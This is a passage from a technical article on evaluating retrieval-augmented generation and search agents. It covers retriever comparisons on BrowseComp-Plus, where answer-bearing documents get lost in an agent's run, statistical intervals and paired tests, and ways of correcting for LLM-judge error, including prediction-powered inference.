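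One of their cases shows how far the methods can disagree. The question was who is president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the birth country of Satyo Husodo. In the original run, the agent found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" at step 2, and the agent concluded that the evidence did not name the president. Coverage and regeneration picked step 1, the judge picked step 3, and only one-step repair picked step 2. Altered facts like this one can be implausible, because a real document is more likely to contain an outdated name than a person's name in place of a country.

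All four methods received the reference answer, so their accuracy on live questions could be lower. The results also can't show whether later faults are harder to find, because each column covers a different set of questions. In the first experiment, the 43, 36 and 21 cases came from 22, 18 and 10 questions, with little overlap between the sets. The researchers have not yet run the obvious control of continuing a run from the same point without inserting a fault, so some of the wrong answers may come from ordinary variation between runs.

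### Comparing retrievers under the same agent

Agents often search the live web, where both the pages and the search engine can change between tests. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that researchers can compare different retrievers under the same agent. Its 830 questions combine vague clues. One asks for a three-author publication about food traditions and science, where one author is an assistant professor in West Bengal and another has a PhD.

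A language model was given the answers and searched for pages that supported them. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and adding to it. Each question has 6.1 evidence documents on average. The collection also contains many distractors, which came from Google searches for parts of each question.

The table compares BM25 with an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The agent models date from 2025 and are now old.

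| Agent model | Retriever | Whole-run recall | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 16.4% | 14.6% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 | 36.9% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Opus 4 | BM25 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 11.2 |
| Opus 4 | Qwen3 | 50.8% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 61.7% | 55.9% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3 | 79.0% | 70.1% | 21.7 |

The better retriever raised accuracy by 14 to 21 points with slightly fewer searches. But whole-run recall also depends heavily on the agent. With BM25, GPT-5 found almost four times as much of the evidence as GPT-4.1. When BM25 received the full question as a single query, its first 1,000 results contained only 13.7% of the evidence.

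In the first version of their paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed only how long a model, gpt-oss-20B, reasoned before acting. With the Qwen3 retriever, longer reasoning raised the average number of searches from 1.9 to 23.9, recall from 17% to 49%, and accuracy from 13% to 35%. Low recall over a whole run therefore doesn't prove that the retriever is at fault.

An oracle test, which gives the model all the labelled evidence, helps to narrow down the fault. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly in this test, so it could read the documents but did not find them when searching. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached 83.3% with the evidence and only 10.4% when it had to search. It averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the search tool. Its main fault was stopping too early, which can't happen in a pipeline that always searches exactly once.

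The comparison is complicated because GPT-5 may have memorized some of the answers. It answered 26% of the questions without any documents, and the researchers suspect that its training data included the benchmark. A model that remembers an answer can search for it by name, which would raise its retrieval recall as well as its accuracy.

### The latest results

Recent agents have nearly solved the original benchmark. The best result comes from *Core* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a search framework unrelated to the claim-filtering method of the same name. With GPT-5.4 as the agent model, *Core* reached 94.9% accuracy and 94.5% whole-run recall. Two other frameworks with the same model and passage index reached 91.5% and 84.7% accuracy.

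The framework searches long passages but shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each. The model can request the surrounding text, and short references replace snippets it has already seen. In a test with a smaller agent model, ordinary passage search gave 62.6% accuracy. Reranking and snippets raised this to 70.8%, and adding context requests and short references raised it to 80.1%. Testing only new retrievers would have missed these gains.

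Larger collections are still difficult. The table gives the framework's results with GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Documents | Questions | Whole-run recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 830 | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6 million | 232 | 57.9% | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix, a web collection | 553 million | 57 | 20.4% | 68.4% |

In the last row, accuracy is more than three times recall. Each question there has about 117 labelled documents on average, and many state the same facts, so an agent needs only a few to answer.

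Recall and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. The leaderboard data from Tevatron, an open-source retrieval project, include two submissions that used GPT-5 with the same commercial search service. One had 80.3% recall and 74.1% accuracy. The other made twice as many searches and had 48.9% recall but 78.4% accuracy. The second system may have answered without checking every clue, or may have counted retrieved documents differently. The leaderboard data don't include the reason for these differences, so comparing recall between submissions is risky.

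### Documents that the model never saw

A search can return a document without the model looking at it. In *Question's Gambit*, Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) tracked this in an agent whose model sees only part of each result list and can ask for more. With GPT-5.5 and BM25, the agent answered 90.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Average recall of the documents containing the answer was 98.1% in the search results, 85.9% in what the agent displayed to the model, and 75.9% in what the model opened or cited.

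They sorted the 79 wrong answers by the first stage that no answer-bearing document got past:

| What happened | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No search returned one | 3 |
| A search returned one, but the model never saw it | 44 |
| The model saw one but did not open or cite it | 9 |
| The model opened or cited one and still answered wrongly | 23 |

If we calculated whole-run recall from everything returned, we would conclude that the model misread its evidence in 76 of these cases, including 44 in which it had no chance to read the answer. The difference between the documents returned and those the model opened corresponds to the difference between pool recall and prompt recall. The operator's log for an agent should therefore cover every step and show which documents the model opened.

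The same study suggests that the opening search affects the rest of the run. Its method splits the question into about ten clues, searches for each one, reranks the combined results and gives the agent the five top-ranked documents before it writes its own first query. Accuracy was 83.1% without this opening search and 90.5% with it, although the later searches used the same retriever. Recall of evidence in the search results rose by two points, but recall of answer-bearing documents among those the model saw rose by 13 points.

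The opening also added a strong reranker, which the agent otherwise lacked, so some of the gain may come from better ranking rather than from searching well early. On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions usually name the events or articles they are about, the opening raised accuracy only from 81.0% to 81.5%, a difference of one question out of 200.

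## Reporting the scores with their uncertainty

A difference of one question out of 200 could easily be due to chance, and so could much larger differences. Readers can judge this only if a report gives the number of questions, the settings and the uncertainty with each score.

### A report that another team can check

The table below is a report on the earlier pipeline that answered 67% of 200 questions correctly. The numbers of sufficient contexts and correct answers come from that example, and the rest are invented.

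| Item | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | 200 employee questions, all answerable from the collection | |
| Label unit | Text span, one per question | |
| Cut-offs | 100 candidates, five passages in the prompt | |
| Recall@100, candidates | 0.82 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Recall@5, prompt | 0.68 | 0.61–0.74 |
| MRR@5 | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Sufficient context | 140 of 200 (70%) | 63–76% |
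| Correct, all questions | 134 of 200 (67%) | 60–73% |
| Correct, sufficient context | 119 of 140 (85%) | 78–90% |
| Correct, insufficient context | 15 of 60 (25%) | 16–37% |
| Abstained, sufficient context | 5 of 140 (4%) | 2–8% |
| Abstained, insufficient context | 25 of 60 (42%) | 30–54% |
| Claims the judge found unsupported by the logged prompt | 102 of 850 (12%) | 9–15% |
| The same rate, corrected for judge error | 9.3% | 3–15% |
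| Answers with at least one such claim, uncorrected | 55 of 170 (32%) | 26–40% |
| Support judge | Model, version and prompt; caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and passed 171 of 180 supported ones | |

The label unit and the source text for the support check belong in the report because changing either changes the scores. Abstentions need two rows, one for those with sufficient context and one for those without, because only the first group are clearly faults.

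The rate of unsupported statements can be much higher per answer than per claim. Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, tested a chatbot that helps an investment fund examine companies before buying them. Between 12% and 20% of its sentences contained something the cited sources did not support, and nearly all its answers included at least one such sentence.

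The team should also share a file with one row per question, so that another team can recalculate the scores and compare its own pipeline on the same questions.

### How wide the intervals are

For a share p measured on n independent questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With a 70% rate on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval is about ±6 points. Halving it would take 800 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from all those that users might ask, and the interval describes how much the score could change with another draw. It doesn't cover faulty labels, or test questions that differ from what users ask.

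This formula works badly for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. It also fails at the extremes. If a chatbot correctly abstains on all 20 unanswerable questions, the formula gives 100% ± 0. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which the table uses for shares of questions:

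(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the 20 abstentions, this gives 84% to 100%.

The interval for claims needs a different calculation because errors cluster within answers. Treating the 850 claims as independent would give an interval of ±2.2 points around the 12%. The interval in the table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.25 between claims in the same answer. With five claims per answer, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 and widens the interval to ±3.1 points. The effect can be larger. On a reading test with many questions about each text, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

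An operator doesn't need to know the correlation. A bootstrap takes it into account automatically:

1. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the claims that belong to each drawn question, and recalculate the rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual claims instead would bring back the false precision. If the questions come in groups, such as several turns of one conversation, the operator should resample whole groups. Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small tests, so bootstrapping doesn't make a set of 30 questions adequate.

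Averaging several answers per question reduces the effect of the generator's variation between runs, but it doesn't add questions, so four answers to each of 200 questions still give a sample of 200 questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

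### Comparing two pipelines on the same questions

Suppose a new reranker raises accuracy from 67% to 74%. If the two scores had come from separate sets of 200 questions, the difference would be 7 ± 9 points, and the reranker might have lowered accuracy.

When both pipelines answer the same questions, a paired test uses the difference on each question. Suppose the new reranker fixed 20 answers, broke six and left 174 unchanged. With b answers fixed and c broken, the standard error of the difference d = (b − c)/n is

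SE = √(((b + c)/n − d²)/n)

This gives 7 ± 5 points, so the improvement is probably real. A sign test treats the 26 changed answers as coin tosses, which would split at least as unevenly as 20 to six about 1% of the time. If the reranker had fixed 40 answers and broken 26, the gain would still be seven points, but the interval would widen to ±8 and include zero.

Pairing and averaging work well together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the smallest statistically significant difference on 164 programming problems is 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one with averaged answers. Those figures are for typical pairs of language models, and RAG pipelines could differ.

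An engineer who tries many settings will eventually find one that seems better by chance. If ten changes have no effect and each is tested independently at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 40%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models at once. A simpler safeguard is to test the winning setting again on new questions.

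### Correcting for judge error

The judge's 12% mixes real faults with false alarms. Its **sensitivity** is the share of unsupported claims that it catches, here 80%, and its **specificity** is the share of supported claims that it passes, here 95%. The rate it reports is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

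true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the example's values, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Nearly 40 of the 102 flagged claims are probably false alarms, because supported claims are much more common than unsupported ones and 5% of supported claims are wrongly flagged.

The correction can also raise the estimated rate of unsupported claims. The support judges at TREC were lenient, and a lenient judge might catch only 40% of unsupported claims while passing 98% of supported ones. If that judge marked 12% of claims as unsupported, the true rate would be 26%.

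The two error rates are also estimates. In the example, they come from 200 further claims that people labelled, each from a different answer by the same pipeline. Only 20 of these were unsupported, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that covers this uncertainty as well as that of the test set. With the allowance for grouped claims, its variance formula gives 9.3% ± 6 points here.

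A bootstrap can do the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of reviewers' comments on papers were similar. It resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

The labelled claims must be a random sample. If people instead check 100 flagged claims and 100 passed ones, they learn how often each verdict is right, but the operator has to weight the two groups by their shares of all claims before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

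#### Prediction-powered inference

ARES uses a different correction, **prediction-powered inference** (PPI). The judge scores everything, people label a small sample, and the average disagreement on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

PPI estimate = judge's rate on the test claims + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled claims)

In the labelled sample, people found 20 unsupported claims (10%). The judge flagged 25 claims (12.5%), of which 16 were among those 20 and nine were false alarms. The estimate is therefore 12% + (10% − 12.5%) = 9.5%.

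A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate and gives the judge's information a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the test claims − judge's rate on the labelled claims)

The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is near 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. Here λ is about 0.42.

| Method | Unsupported-claim rate | 95% interval |
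|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12.0% | ±3.1 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Standard correction | 9.3% | ±6.0 points |
| PPI | 9.5% | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | 9.8% | ±3.4 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval ignores the judge's errors. PPI is more precise than the standard correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for cases where the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same population.

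PPI depends more heavily on that condition. Suppose the labelled claims came from an older version of the pipeline in which 20% of claims were unsupported. This judge would also flag 20% of them, because its misses and false alarms would cancel out. PPI would then leave the judge's 12% uncorrected, whereas the standard formula would still give 9.3%. Lee and colleagues prefer the standard formula for this reason.

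#### When a small human sample is enough

In the example, the 200 human labels alone give a more precise estimate than either the standard correction or basic PPI. PPI++ improves on that estimate, but only about as much as another 90 human labels would. If the operator only wants to know whether the rate is nearer 10% or 30%, the human labels are enough. The judge is still useful for finding individual answers to inspect.

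Martinon and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 121 questions, had GPT-4o judge them all and had people judge a sample. On some topics, GPT-4o agreed with people hardly more often than expected by chance. On IT questions, it rated about twice as many answers free of off-topic content as people did. The PPI++ estimates were almost the same as those from the human judgments alone, with similar uncertainty, so GPT-4o's judgments had added very little.

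A judge's scores are worth correcting only if the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues compared the standard correction, applied to an unlimited number of judged examples, with directly using as many human labels as the correction needs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be worthwhile when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though a judge was on an easier benchmark.

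Saad-Falcon and colleagues had better results with ARES. They tried between 25 and 400 human labels and found that PPI needed at least 150. On real pipelines, the resulting intervals were six to seven points wide on average and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. In a separate test on nine artificial systems, one shared set of 300 labels ranked the systems better than a separate set of 150 for each system, with 78% fewer labels in total. But those systems contained the same kinds of good and bad examples in different proportions, so the judge's errors probably varied less than they would between real pipelines.

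#### A judge that treats two pipelines differently

Reusing one set of human labels for two pipelines can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one LLM judge's raw verdicts placed Gemma 12.7 points behind. The standard correction with shared error rates placed Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead as 15 points.

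The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The standard correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error.

The same could happen when an operator replaces a generator. Suppose the new one paraphrases more freely, and the judge passes only 90% of its supported claims instead of 95%. If the judge flags 12% of claims as unsupported for both generators, the corrected rates are 9.3% for the old one and 2.9% for the new one. Using the judge's error rates from the old generator to correct both scores would hide this improvement. The operator should label a sample from each pipeline, and draw only a weak conclusion if J is low or differs clearly between them.

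### Why one composite score is not enough

Some evaluations combine several scores into one number. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) averages completeness, conciseness and verifiability to correlate human judgements with metrics that produce a single score. Averaging is reasonable for that purpose, but for diagnosis, *RAGTrace* (2025) warns that system-level scores often mask failures in particular components.

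The two invented pipelines below have the same composite score, which is the average of the first three rows. The last two rows show the value of each repair, calculated with the earlier formulas on the assumption that both pipelines answer 30% of questions correctly when the context is insufficient.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.90 |
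| Correctness | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Composite** | **0.72** | **0.72** |
| Correct when the context is sufficient | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gain from perfect retrieval | 4 points | 24 points |
| Gain from perfect reading | 27 points | 6 points |

Pipeline A needs a better generator and pipeline B needs better retrieval. Weighting the components differently would break the tie, but it would not show which part of each pipeline to fix.

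An average also assigns weights that nobody may have chosen. Here, faithfulness and sufficient context have equal weight. If a longer prompt raised sufficient context by ten points, lowered faithfulness by ten and left correctness the same, the composite would not change, although users would get more invented claims. A team that needs one number for ranking should publish the components beside it.

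### Monitoring without reference answers

Live questions have no reference answers or relevance labels, so correctness, recall and nDCG can't be calculated. An LLM judge can label the retrieved passages, but recall also depends on the relevant passages the retriever missed.

Faithfulness and the share of sufficient contexts can still be measured because neither needs reference answers or labels. The operator can also count abstentions and use a program to check whether each citation points to a passage in the prompt. Martinon and colleagues found that their chatbot reproduced the source identifiers correctly 99% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether the sources supported the sentences that cited them.

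If you measure only faithfulness, you can miss a serious retrieval fault. Suppose a rebuilt index loses part of the staff handbook. The table shows what might happen with a generator that abstains when evidence is missing and with one that answers from whatever it receives.

| | Before | After, cautious generator | After, incautious generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 on labelled questions | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
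| Sufficient context | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| Abstentions | 15% | 27% | 15% |
| Faithfulness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The cautious generator's remaining answers are as well supported as before, so the problem is visible only in its abstentions. The incautious generator gives wrong answers that are faithful to the wrong passages, as in the example about days of sick leave, so neither its abstentions nor its faithfulness score changes.

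Real scores can be just as steady. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, faithfulness stayed between 0.893 and 0.902 across all the retrieval strategies. The paper attributes this to a prompt that instructed the generator to use only the retrieved passages and to state when evidence was lacking. DeepEval's lenient definition of faithfulness probably also contributed.

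Signals from the search itself, such as the retriever's scores and the similarity between passages, are weak substitutes for recall. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested five predictors based on such signals across 3,610 questions. None correlated above about 0.2 with how much the passages improved the answer, or above 0.3 with the answer's quality, so a single signal of this kind is too weak to identify individual bad answers. Combining different kinds of signals, including how predictable the text was to the generator, gave better predictions.

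The most dependable check is to run the labelled test questions on a schedule and after every change to the index. Measuring recall this way doesn't require the generator, so it takes little compute. A paired test can compare each run with the last. The test set also needs new questions from the logs, or it will miss problems with subjects employees have only recently started asking about.

A live score can change because the judge has changed, even if the pipeline has not. For example, the reported unsupported-claim rate can jump when the judge's supplier updates its model. Rerunning the judge on the same few hundred human-labelled claims after each update would show whether its sensitivity or specificity had changed.
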